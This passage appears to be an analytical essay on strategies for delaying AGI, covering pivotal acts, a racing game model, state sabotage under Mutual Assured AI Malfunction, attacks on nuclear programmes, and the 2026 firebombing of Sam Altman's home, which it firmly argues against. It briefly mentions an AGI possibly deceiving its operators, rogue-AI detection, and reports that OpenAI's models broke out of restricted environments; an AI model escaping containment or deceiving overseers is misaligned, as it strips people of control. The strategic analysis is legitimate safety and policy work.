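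They could give the powerful AI exactly the goal they chose, and that goal could still have a flaw nobody had found. Cederborg gives the example of a prominent proposal to have an AI combine the considered wishes of all humanity through a kind of parliament. He says nobody noticed for years that the proposal would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

The scenario has many unlikely details, and Cederborg assumes away most other problems to isolate this one. But the same pressure could arise among ordinary people. If launching the AI takes a two-thirds majority, a group that has one but expects to lose it within a few years has a reason to launch now. If there is a 5% chance in each year of waiting that some faction forces an early launch, the chance of getting through thirty years of research is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If the yearly chance is 1%, it is 74%. Running researchers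 at high speed would not avoid this problem, because their disagreements would speed up as well.

A commenter objected that, by definition, an act that does not buy enough time is not pivotal. This settles what the word means, but a group deciding whether to act would still not know how long its own members would wait.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

Most of these dangers arise once somebody has a powerful AI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to a much earlier stage of the plan, when an institution merely intends to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts hacking, destroying hardware, manipulative media campaigns and threats as force, even if nobody gets hurt. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported this, and others who joked about it so ambiguously that listeners could not tell whether they meant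 it.

An institution with such a plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust other organisations, which will then stop cooperating. As the group grows, its members will know each other less well and start to suspect new colleagues with different opinions of wanting to abandon the plan. If the group acquires a powerful technology, people who have waited years to use it will feel pressure to act before a competitor can stop them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of a company would have reason to fear such employees, because people willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day violate their own employer's.

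Rivals will also find out, because staff change jobs and talk. They will expect to lose control of the future if they come second, and may fear for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Both fears encourage them to hurry and take more risks. A plan meant to buy time can therefore reduce the time left for alignment, starting years before anyone can carry it out.

Critch gives no example of an organisation where this happened, so his claims about staff and morale are predictions. His claim about rivals is easier to examine because it follows from their incentives. He was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy in 2022, but rivals may fear a takeover even if nobody has announced one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a treaty would be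 extremely unstable because each side would race for a decisive advantage and expect the other to do the same.

### A racing game

*Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* models the worry about rivals as a game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. Each AI built has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the developer that finishes first gets *u₁* and the other gets a smaller amount, *u₂*.

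In one version, the winner immediately shuts down the loser, so there is only ever one AI and one chance of catastrophe. In the other, the loser is allowed to continue, so if both developers race, they build two AIs, and both have to be safe to avoid catastrophe.

Suppose *p* is 60%, *u₁* is 1 and *u₂* is 0.8, so the developers care only slightly about who wins. The table gives one developer's average result.

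| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Winner shuts down loser: race | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Winner shuts down loser: hold back | −0.28 | 0 |
| No shutdown: race | −0.70 | −0.20 |
| No shutdown: hold back | −0.28 | 0 |

Without a shutdown, a developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. But if the winner would shut down the other project, a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, because catastrophe is equally likely whether or not it joins and racing gives it a chance of winning. Both developers could therefore end up in a race that each would prefer to avoid.

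This kind of race is possible in the shutdown version however small the difference between *u₁* and *u₂*. Without a shutdown, both developers will race only if

**p < (u₁ − u₂) / (u₁ + u₂ + 2)**

which in this example means a risk below about 5%. In both versions, two developers that are holding back will continue to do so if *p* is above *u₁* / (1 + *u₁*), or 50% here.

With the numbers in the table, racing in the shutdown version is the better choice only for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 83% likely to race. The post is therefore wrong to claim that mutual restraint can't survive even a tiny chance that the rival will slip. The threshold falls to 50% if *u₂* is 0, so that a rival's victory is no better than having no AGI, and to 40% if *u₂* is −0.5. Critch's point about fear matters because a developer that expects its rival to attack it will value the rival's victory less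 and will start racing on less suspicion.

If both developers in the game are going to race anyway, a shutdown lowers the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 60%, because only one of them gets to build an AI. Whether the plan makes the world safer depends on how much racing it causes.

The model assumes that the shutdown always works and does no damage, and that the developers are equally capable. *Pause from behind losing heroically* considers a developer that is certain to lose. That developer might as well pause, since it will lose either way and pausing lowers the risk of an AI takeover. Under some conditions, the leader's best response is to pause too. A credible threat of shutdown may therefore have much less effect on a distant follower than on a close competitor, but the leading companies are now close competitors.

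### Who should be able to shut AI down

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction. He also agrees that after one group builds a safe AGI, somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world, rather than just that group, allows other projects to continue. It doesn't follow that the first group must stop them by force, because somebody else could stop them. A company is likely to develop other surprising abilities before AGI. It could demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they could help bring in regulation.

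He therefore supports developing a way to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. He thinks this would be better than explosives, but that AGI developers should not plan or build it. Using an AGI to do it would add another danger, because the AGI might be deceiving its operators. MIRI's later draft treaty similarly allows states, but not companies, to attack a facility as a last resort.

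*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* extends this into an alternative to the pivotal act. Critch writes that humanity may well need a large change of direction, but that many institutions could each make part of it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. The process would change the world in stages and alarm fewer people, and no laboratory would need staff willing to attack its competitors. Critch claims that such a process is safer and more practical than a single act, but not that humanity will manage it.

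Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. Critch had not said who would control the devices, what would happen to countries that refused, or how anyone would keep the controllers friendly to their citizens. Another commenter asked what the system would do about a rogue AI that seemed to be in China or Russia, and how often it would raise a false alarm. A third doubted that anyone could make the detectors secure, since software complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complicated enough for a rogue AI to hack.

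These objections to the example are strong, and they show that dividing up the work does not make a radical outcome mild. But many governments acting in public would still differ from one company acting in secret, because the governments could discuss, refuse or reverse each part. The difficulties with monitoring and outsiders are much the same as those facing MIRI's treaty.

Other critics thought Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. One wrote that people who want one developer to act alone have usually thought of governments but do not expect them to listen. Telling these people that the task belongs to the United Nations, or that "Humanity should do X", does not give them a plan, the commenter argued. The same commenter agreed with Critch that talk of aggressive acts can do damage, and thought that urging companies to take such action without having any influence over them might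 be the worst choice, since it alarms people and achieves nothing.

MIRI has since turned to governments, which brings it closer to Critch's position. It has also lost hope in a technical solution, which counts against pivotal acts because a developer cannot safely use an AGI that it is unable to align.

### Whether to discuss it at all

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to shunning people who talk about pivotal acts. He argued from a hypothetical 10% chance that humanity will need such an act. If everyone treats the subject as villainous, nobody will have thought it through if the need arises, and a developer may rush into a half-formed plan. He would prefer decades of open debate in which people compare options and assign probabilities.

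He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that refuses to take drastic action is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster from any cause more likely. A ban on a new medical test, for instance, prevents any harm from the test while the disease spreads.

His 10% figure lets us compare the two sides. If open planning raised the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in the worlds that need a pivotal act, it would add 1 point overall. But if the planning also frightened developers into racing, it would do net harm once it lowered the chance of survival in the other 90% of worlds by more than about 1.1 points. The harm Critch worries about does not have to be very large to offset the harm Bensinger worries about, and nobody has measured either.

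Scholars discussing an idea should frighten rivals much less than a company hiring people to carry it out. One commenter made a similar distinction, saying that humanity might need a pivotal act but that the companies advancing AI had shown too little judgement to be trusted with one. Bensinger's case is strongest for open research by people who could not carry out the act themselves, while Critch's objections apply most strongly to developers.

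Bensinger compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. He did not see it as a Hail Mary that people attempt because they want another chance. The comparison fits if survival requires such an act, but other researchers think there are many ways to survive.

### Reducing the risk bit by bit

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* partly in response to *AGI Ruin*. He accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the world may respond badly even if everyone recognises the danger. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned ones are dangerous, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. Each of these lowers the risk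 somewhat, and none has to be decisive. He thinks the search for a decisive act leads to unrealistic ideas about what AI companies should do.

The arithmetic of repeated risks supports him up to a point. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% a year, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten years and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely rises from zero to about 81%, even though no single year's improvement would count as pivotal under Arbital's definition. But if the risk in the first year is 90%, halving it every year leaves only about a 3% chance of survival, because most of the improvement comes too late.

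Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how suddenly dangerous AI will arrive. One reader of Christiano's post commented that the sharper the jump in ability, the more a good outcome depends on a drastic intervention, because small measures won't have time to add up. If abilities grow more smoothly, people will see smaller failures first and can respond to them.

A critic of the term "pivotal act" compared AI to nuclear power. Heroic firefighters may save a reactor in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing the next. The critic also expected developers to have a commercial reason to want some alignment, since obedient systems are more useful. Bensinger replied that AGI is unlike anything before it, so the history of other complex systems might be a poor guide, and that people following a general rule against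 heroic solutions would have no warning if AGI were an exception.

So far, the events of 2026 fit the gradual picture better than the sudden one. OpenAI's agents did real damage well before any system could destroy the world, which is the kind of early evidence Critch hoped would persuade outsiders. This does not rule out a sudden jump later, because a system capable of taking over might behave well until it could succeed. But a developer that had secretly prepared to disable its rivals would have found it much harder to publish what went wrong or let outside evaluators look for more flaws.

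## Sabotage by states

Governments could sabotage AI projects with the spies, hackers and armed forces they already have, whereas a company would need a powerful and obedient AI to shut down its rivals. Some governments have begun to treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. An American analyst has since suggested that Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China is about to build AGI first.

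A government's attack might well cause some delay, and how long it lasts depends on how fast the target recovers. The harm depends mostly on how the target responds.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for restraining AI by threatening sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the AI data company Scale AI.

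"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Each state would therefore threaten to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage would begin with small, secret interference and escalate to open attacks, giving the rival a chance to back down at each step.

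A threat that works persuades the rival to hold back without an attack, and the delay can last as long as the rival believes the threat. If the threat fails, the state that made it has to attack or back down, and an attack gains only the time the rival needs to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they want the threat to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on inspections. They doubt that wary governments would accept a voluntary halt without being able to detect and stop cheating.

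MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a country that launches a nuclear attack expects the victim's surviving weapons to destroy it. MAIM depends on acting before a rival finishes its project, so it doesn't require the ability to retaliate. It can also deter a project even if the builders would never find out who sabotaged it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) separates two kinds of deterrence. Under denial, a state holds back because it expects its project to fail. Under punishment, it holds back because it expects to suffer some further loss. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which may be too weak. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives its project up. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a project succeeds despite sabotage, *G* is what the state would gain from success,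 and *C* is what an attack would cost it beyond the loss of the project. The threat deters a state that weighs these amounts only if

**(1 − p) × C > p × G**

If *C* is zero, the state has nothing to lose by trying. If *G* is 100 and *p* is 10%, *C* must be more than 11 to deter it. A threat large enough to deter may therefore have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and MIRI considers such attacks far more dangerous.

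Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that carries on. The rival has to divert money from research to protection. It may also choose less alarming methods, and if it refuses all inspection, other states learn something about its intentions.

It is uncertain whether states would behave this way. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps and gives the first, which concerns how threatening China will find an American lead, about a 70% chance. If the argument had four steps, each with a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have a 24% chance of holding.

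### Knowing when to act

Each side needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors without human help. Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A developer can automate its research a little at a time, so no single step seems to justify an attack.

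MIRI adds that a red line at automated research is about the latest point at which a state could react. Some people think that a system capable of such research could improve itself dangerously within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But an attack on a power grid is at least easy to recognise once it has happened.

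States can't enforce even a clear red line if they can't detect a rival crossing it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who notice China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a new method that needs few chips. Senior American officials said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025.

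False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and intelligence agencies judge correctly 90% of the time whether it is. They would raise a correct alarm in 1.8% of years and a false one in 9.8%, so about five in six alarms would be false.

Inspections could reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI prefers earlier red lines that outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. These are close to the limits in its proposed treaty.

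### Escalation and early strikes

A threat of sabotage is also weak if the target can threaten something worse in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the United States expects this, the Chinese threat loses its force.

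Uncertainty can also push both sides to attack early. A state that thinks its rival is about to strike may strike first, and the rival, knowing this, may do the same. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so there may never be a moment when one country is about to gain complete dominance. A state that expected such a moment could start a war over a danger that did not exist.

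Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that frightened states might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would make an attack less likely. Papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) consider whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race.

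The reply is fair about the talks and inspections. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, and they think this would be right. If that happened, more of the false alarms would end in attacks.

Some researchers would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect and disperse its computers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI industries harder to damage. These measures might lower the risk of war, but they would gain no time for alignment. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy does not aim to restrict the pace of AI. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a state can deter a rival's project only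 while it is able to damage it.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody has yet tried to stop a country from building superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was helping Iraq to build. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons programme. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The delay caused by the raid is hard to measure in years because Iraq had no weapons programme before it.

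The cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which became public in 2010, used a computer worm called Stuxnet. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (New York Times, 2012) reported an internal American estimate that the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka checked such claims against international inspectors' records in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She found the evidence of a serious effect circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack might even have benefited Iran on balance. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and later installed many more.

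In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. In an early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years, and the director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several facilities. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

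These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding a whole industry takes longer than getting a few machines running. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the strikes. It then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. Outsiders could not tell how far the programme had shrunk or whether part of it was continuing in secret. Less than a year later, Iran and the United States were in conflict again.

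Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied a wider set of cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covering every known attack on a nuclear programme from 1941 to 2000 and every attack that a state seriously considered. States were more likely to attack a country, or consider attacking it, if they had fought it before, if it was highly autocratic, and if its foreign policy was very different from their own. For the United States, China meets all three conditions to some degree. These findings help predict who might attack, but not how much time an attack would gain.

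### Recovery after an attack

The Iraqi case suggests a simple way to think about recovery. Suppose that a programme needs *W* more years of work, an attack destroys *D* years' worth, and the state then works *m* times as fast as before. The attack delays completion by

**(W + D) / m − W**

The table shows the result when an attack destroys two years of work.

| Before the attack | Same effort afterwards | Effort rises by a third | Effort doubles |
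|---|---|---|---|
| Six years from finishing | 2 years later | No change | 2 years sooner |
| One year from finishing | 2 years later | 15 months later | 6 months later |

An early attack can easily backfire because the target has years to work harder. A late attack is harder to recover from, but the attacker has to recognise that the rival is nearly finished, and critics of MAIM doubt that intelligence agencies can do this. In 1981 Israel attacked a reactor early, before it was running.

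### Chips, software and knowledge

Chips are the part of an AI programme most like centrifuges, because they are physical objects and developers need thousands of them in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are hard to hide, and that protecting them would take time a developer cannot spare. Mazarr replies that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI reports informal evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and AI progress slowed but did not stop.

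Better methods can also make up for lost chips. MIRI's proposed treaty cites a rate of improvement that cuts the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that rate continues, losing 11% of a country's chips, the same share as the centrifuges damaged at Natanz, would delay a given ability by less than six weeks, and losing 90% would delay it by about two years. The real delays might be longer, since researchers with fewer chips also discover new methods more slowly.

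Software differs more from nuclear material, because a trained model is a set of files and a developer can keep copies in several places. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This makes sense for a state that fears domination, but it fails as a way to postpone dangerous AI, since two governments would then have the system instead of one.

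Knowledge is the hardest part to destroy. Iraq's scientists survived the raid on Osirak, and AI researchers can move to other countries and companies. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware, algorithms and knowledge spread. More actors then have a reason to acquire it. A state that relied on sabotage would need to watch a growing number of smaller projects that are easier to hide.

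The gain from sabotage also depends on whose project it stops. If the United States disabled every Chinese project, American companies could still build AGI just as soon, although they would have less reason to hurry. If China disabled every American project, the first AGI would be delayed by China's lag, which averaged seven months in Epoch AI's comparison. In the lottery model with AGI ten years away, an extra seven months adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of a solution. The gain would be much larger if sabotage made both countries stop, but they would have to stay stopped while each suspected the other of preparing another attack.

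### A major war as a source of delay

A few people, including rank-biserial in the April 2022 exchange, have suggested in forum comments that even a world war might help, because it would destroy data centres and chip factories. In another discussion, a commenter guessed that a nuclear war could gain hundreds or thousands of years if someone "did the nuclear war right". The commenter meant this as an example of how far someone might go, admitted it was basically a delaying tactic, and preferred to work on other kinds of AI that might be easier to make safe.

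One reply to rank-biserial was that setting back chip production by a decade is only a brief delay on a timeline that could last billions of years. This is true, but a brief delay can still be valuable if researchers solve alignment during it. In the lottery model, if AGI is ten years away, ten more years of research raise the chance of a solution from about 18% to 33%.

A major war would probably keep researchers from using those years. It would kill some of them, and governments would put many others to work on weapons. If alignment research stopped until people had rebuilt the factories, the war would have killed people and left the chance of a solution at 18%.

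The deaths from a war can outweigh the benefit of the delay even if research continues at full speed. Suppose a nuclear war killed half of the 8 billion people now alive. A 33% chance of survival for the remaining 4 billion gives an average of 1.3 billion survivors, compared with about 1.4 billion from an 18% chance for all 8 billion without the war. A less deadly war could give a higher average than no war. But this calculation ignores the years that people killed in the war would have lived before AI arrived, and it assumes that everyone will die unless researchers solve alignment.

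The argument also assumes that war would slow AI down. The sceptical reply in 2022 was that governments at war would notice AI and race each other to build it. There is a precedent in Rotblat, who kept his idea for an atomic bomb to himself until war broke out. If AGI is ten years away, a war that delays it by three years adds 4.8 percentage points to the chance of a solution, and one that brings it three years closer subtracts 5.1. War would therefore have to be slightly more likely to slow AI than to speed it up just to leave the chance of a solution unchanged. Nobody in these discussions offered evidence that war is more likely to slow AI.

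Even someone who counts the lives of all future generations has to show that war would raise humanity's chance of survival. A nuclear war might end civilisation or leave it unable to recover, and the survivors would face the same alignment problem once they could make chips again.

Another commenter, discussing plans to smash the world's computers, thought that people who could agree to do that could probably agree to the much less destructive step of not building AGI. War appeals to some pessimists because it needs no agreement. But once the factories were running again, a lasting halt would depend on an agreement between governments that had just fought each other.

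## Sabotage and violence by private persons

A private person has few of a government's means of delaying AI and none of its authority to use force. But some critics claim that anyone who sincerely expected AI to kill everyone would already be attacking the companies that build it. According to *You can't trust violence*, people have said this online for several years, while those who worry about extinction have firmly opposed violence.

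### The charge of inconsistency

Some critics conclude that people who warn that AI could kill everyone do not believe it, since they stay peaceful. Others conclude that the belief must be false, or too dangerous to spread, because it would justify terrorism. Yudkowsky calls this second inference deranged in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after an April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Whether AI can kill everyone depends on the technology, not on what a frightened person might do after hearing about it. A forum commenter made a milder complaint, that refusing even to discuss violence seems inconsistent with a high estimate of the risk.

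All of these arguments assume that violence might lower the risk. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies would not cure the child, so it makes no difference whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. One reader thought an attacker would not recognise himself in this comparison, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the head of an AI company has some influence on AI. The reader suggested using a parent who attacks cigarette smokers instead, because smoking causes cancer but attacking smokers would not treat the child.

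Yudkowsky thinks violence would not work mainly because AI companies would replace anyone they lost. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company's AI laboratory, Google would fire and replace him. He also argues that losing 5% of the world's AI research would delay superintelligence by less than 5%, since research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. Even a 5% slowdown would gain only about six months if AGI is ten years away, which in the earlier lottery model adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a solution. An attack on one person would remove far less than 5% of the research.

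He also addresses young people who might take the taunts seriously. He says some supporters of rapid AI development openly goad their opponents towards violence, which they would not do if they expected it to hurt AI more than it helped their own side. This is weak evidence, because people often taunt opponents without working out the consequences, but it is at least a reason not to take tactical advice from them.

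### Ethics and the price of failure

The consequences of an attack on an AI company would include side effects such as injured bystanders, supporters who leave the movement, and politicians who stop listening to it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about side effects with the example of robbing a bank for the poor. He advises people who don't think of such effects unprompted to stop calculating expected utilities and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. Otherwise, he warns, they will end up like film villains whose grand schemes the audience can see will fail.

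In the same April 2022 post he wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He allows that there might be something to argue about if breaking a moral rule really would save the world, but he believes that no extreme and unethical act would do so in practice. He therefore calls himself only a "relatively" safe person to be near while the world is ending. When his imagined questioner says that some of his fans seem less safe, he replies that he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows.

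His restraint depends on a factual claim, so it would not stop someone convinced that a particular attack would work. The stricter rule in his earlier writing on ethical injunctions does cover this case, because under it people should refuse even when the act seems right. The unilateralist's curse is another reason for a strict rule, because of all the people who could carry out an attack, the one who does so has probably misjudged it most.

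*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence could make extinction more likely, which matters even to someone who already puts the risk at 98%, because a rise to 99% would halve the remaining chance of survival. It also warns of outcomes worse than extinction if people in a bitter conflict threatened each other with what they might do once they had more powerful AI. The essay answers the view that a 98% risk leaves nothing to lose, though it does not show that violence would have these effects.

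### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and he was still missing the following April. Someone worried about extinction had called AI companies to warn their security teams about him, and describes doing so in *You can't trust violence*.

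On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting an outside gate on fire but hurting nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. State prosecutors charged him with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. He could face between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors added firearm and explosives charges, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years.

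Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer had called the case a "property crime, at best", in WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

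The public knows about the motive from investigators, not from a verdict. According to court filings, Moreno-Gama wrote that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that the authorities also say he wrote that he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. If this is accurate, he was partly trying to prove his sincerity, which is what the taunt calls for. Even convincing proof of it would gain no time for alignment.

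There is no sign that the attack slowed AI development. OpenAI paused some of its work later in the year, but that was because its own models had broken out of their restricted environments.

Even an attack that gained a little time could easily have done more harm than good. In the lottery model with AGI ten years away, an attack certain to gain a week would still be harmful on balance if it lowered the chance of a twenty-year worldwide halt from 1% to below about 0.88%.

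### The movement's response

The organisations that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writes that most of the prominent people worried about extinction have for years condemned all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law. He expects keeping the peace to take more work as tensions rise.

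PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they considered ambiguous. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI reported that he had also joined its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told that it would, he stopped posting.

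PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because without them desperate people would be isolated, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, and one of Stop AI's leaders similarly wants to give people "something other than violence to do". But the two groups' rules did not stop the suspect, assuming that he carried out the attack. A firm ban keeps violence out of a group, but it may also cut a troubled person off from the people best placed to talk him out of it. Others could also warn the likely victims, as the person who made the calls about Kirchner did.

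PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether to break the law nonviolently. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's founders because they favoured unlawful civil disobedience. One founder, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He had earlier held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Breaking a court order is very different from threatening lives. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent and that it removed both founders in 2025.

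### Blame for violent acts

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some prominent people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Altman was more conciliatory, saying that fear and anxiety about AI "is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with attempted murder*.

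Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed the protest groups for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic claims can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He pointed out that the Luddites, early nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after others ignored their complaints about how employers were introducing machines. He therefore recommends talking to AI's opponents.

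Yudkowsky anticipated the accusation in 2022, when he had an imagined questioner ask whether plain talk might drive fools to desperation. He answered that he had spent years trying not to cause panic and that this had not worked particularly well. He also thought that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger. In 2026 he added that leaders should ask their supporters to behave, but that no movement can succeed at this every time because mental illness is so common.

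The risk that one listener might become violent should not stop everyone from discussing a threat to the whole world. But a person who hears only that everyone will soon die may conclude that anything is permitted, so leaders who make that prediction should also explain why violence would make things worse.

### Evidence on violence and public support

Yudkowsky claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, especially in countries with functioning police. The best-known evidence is Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to more people being willing to join a peaceful campaign.

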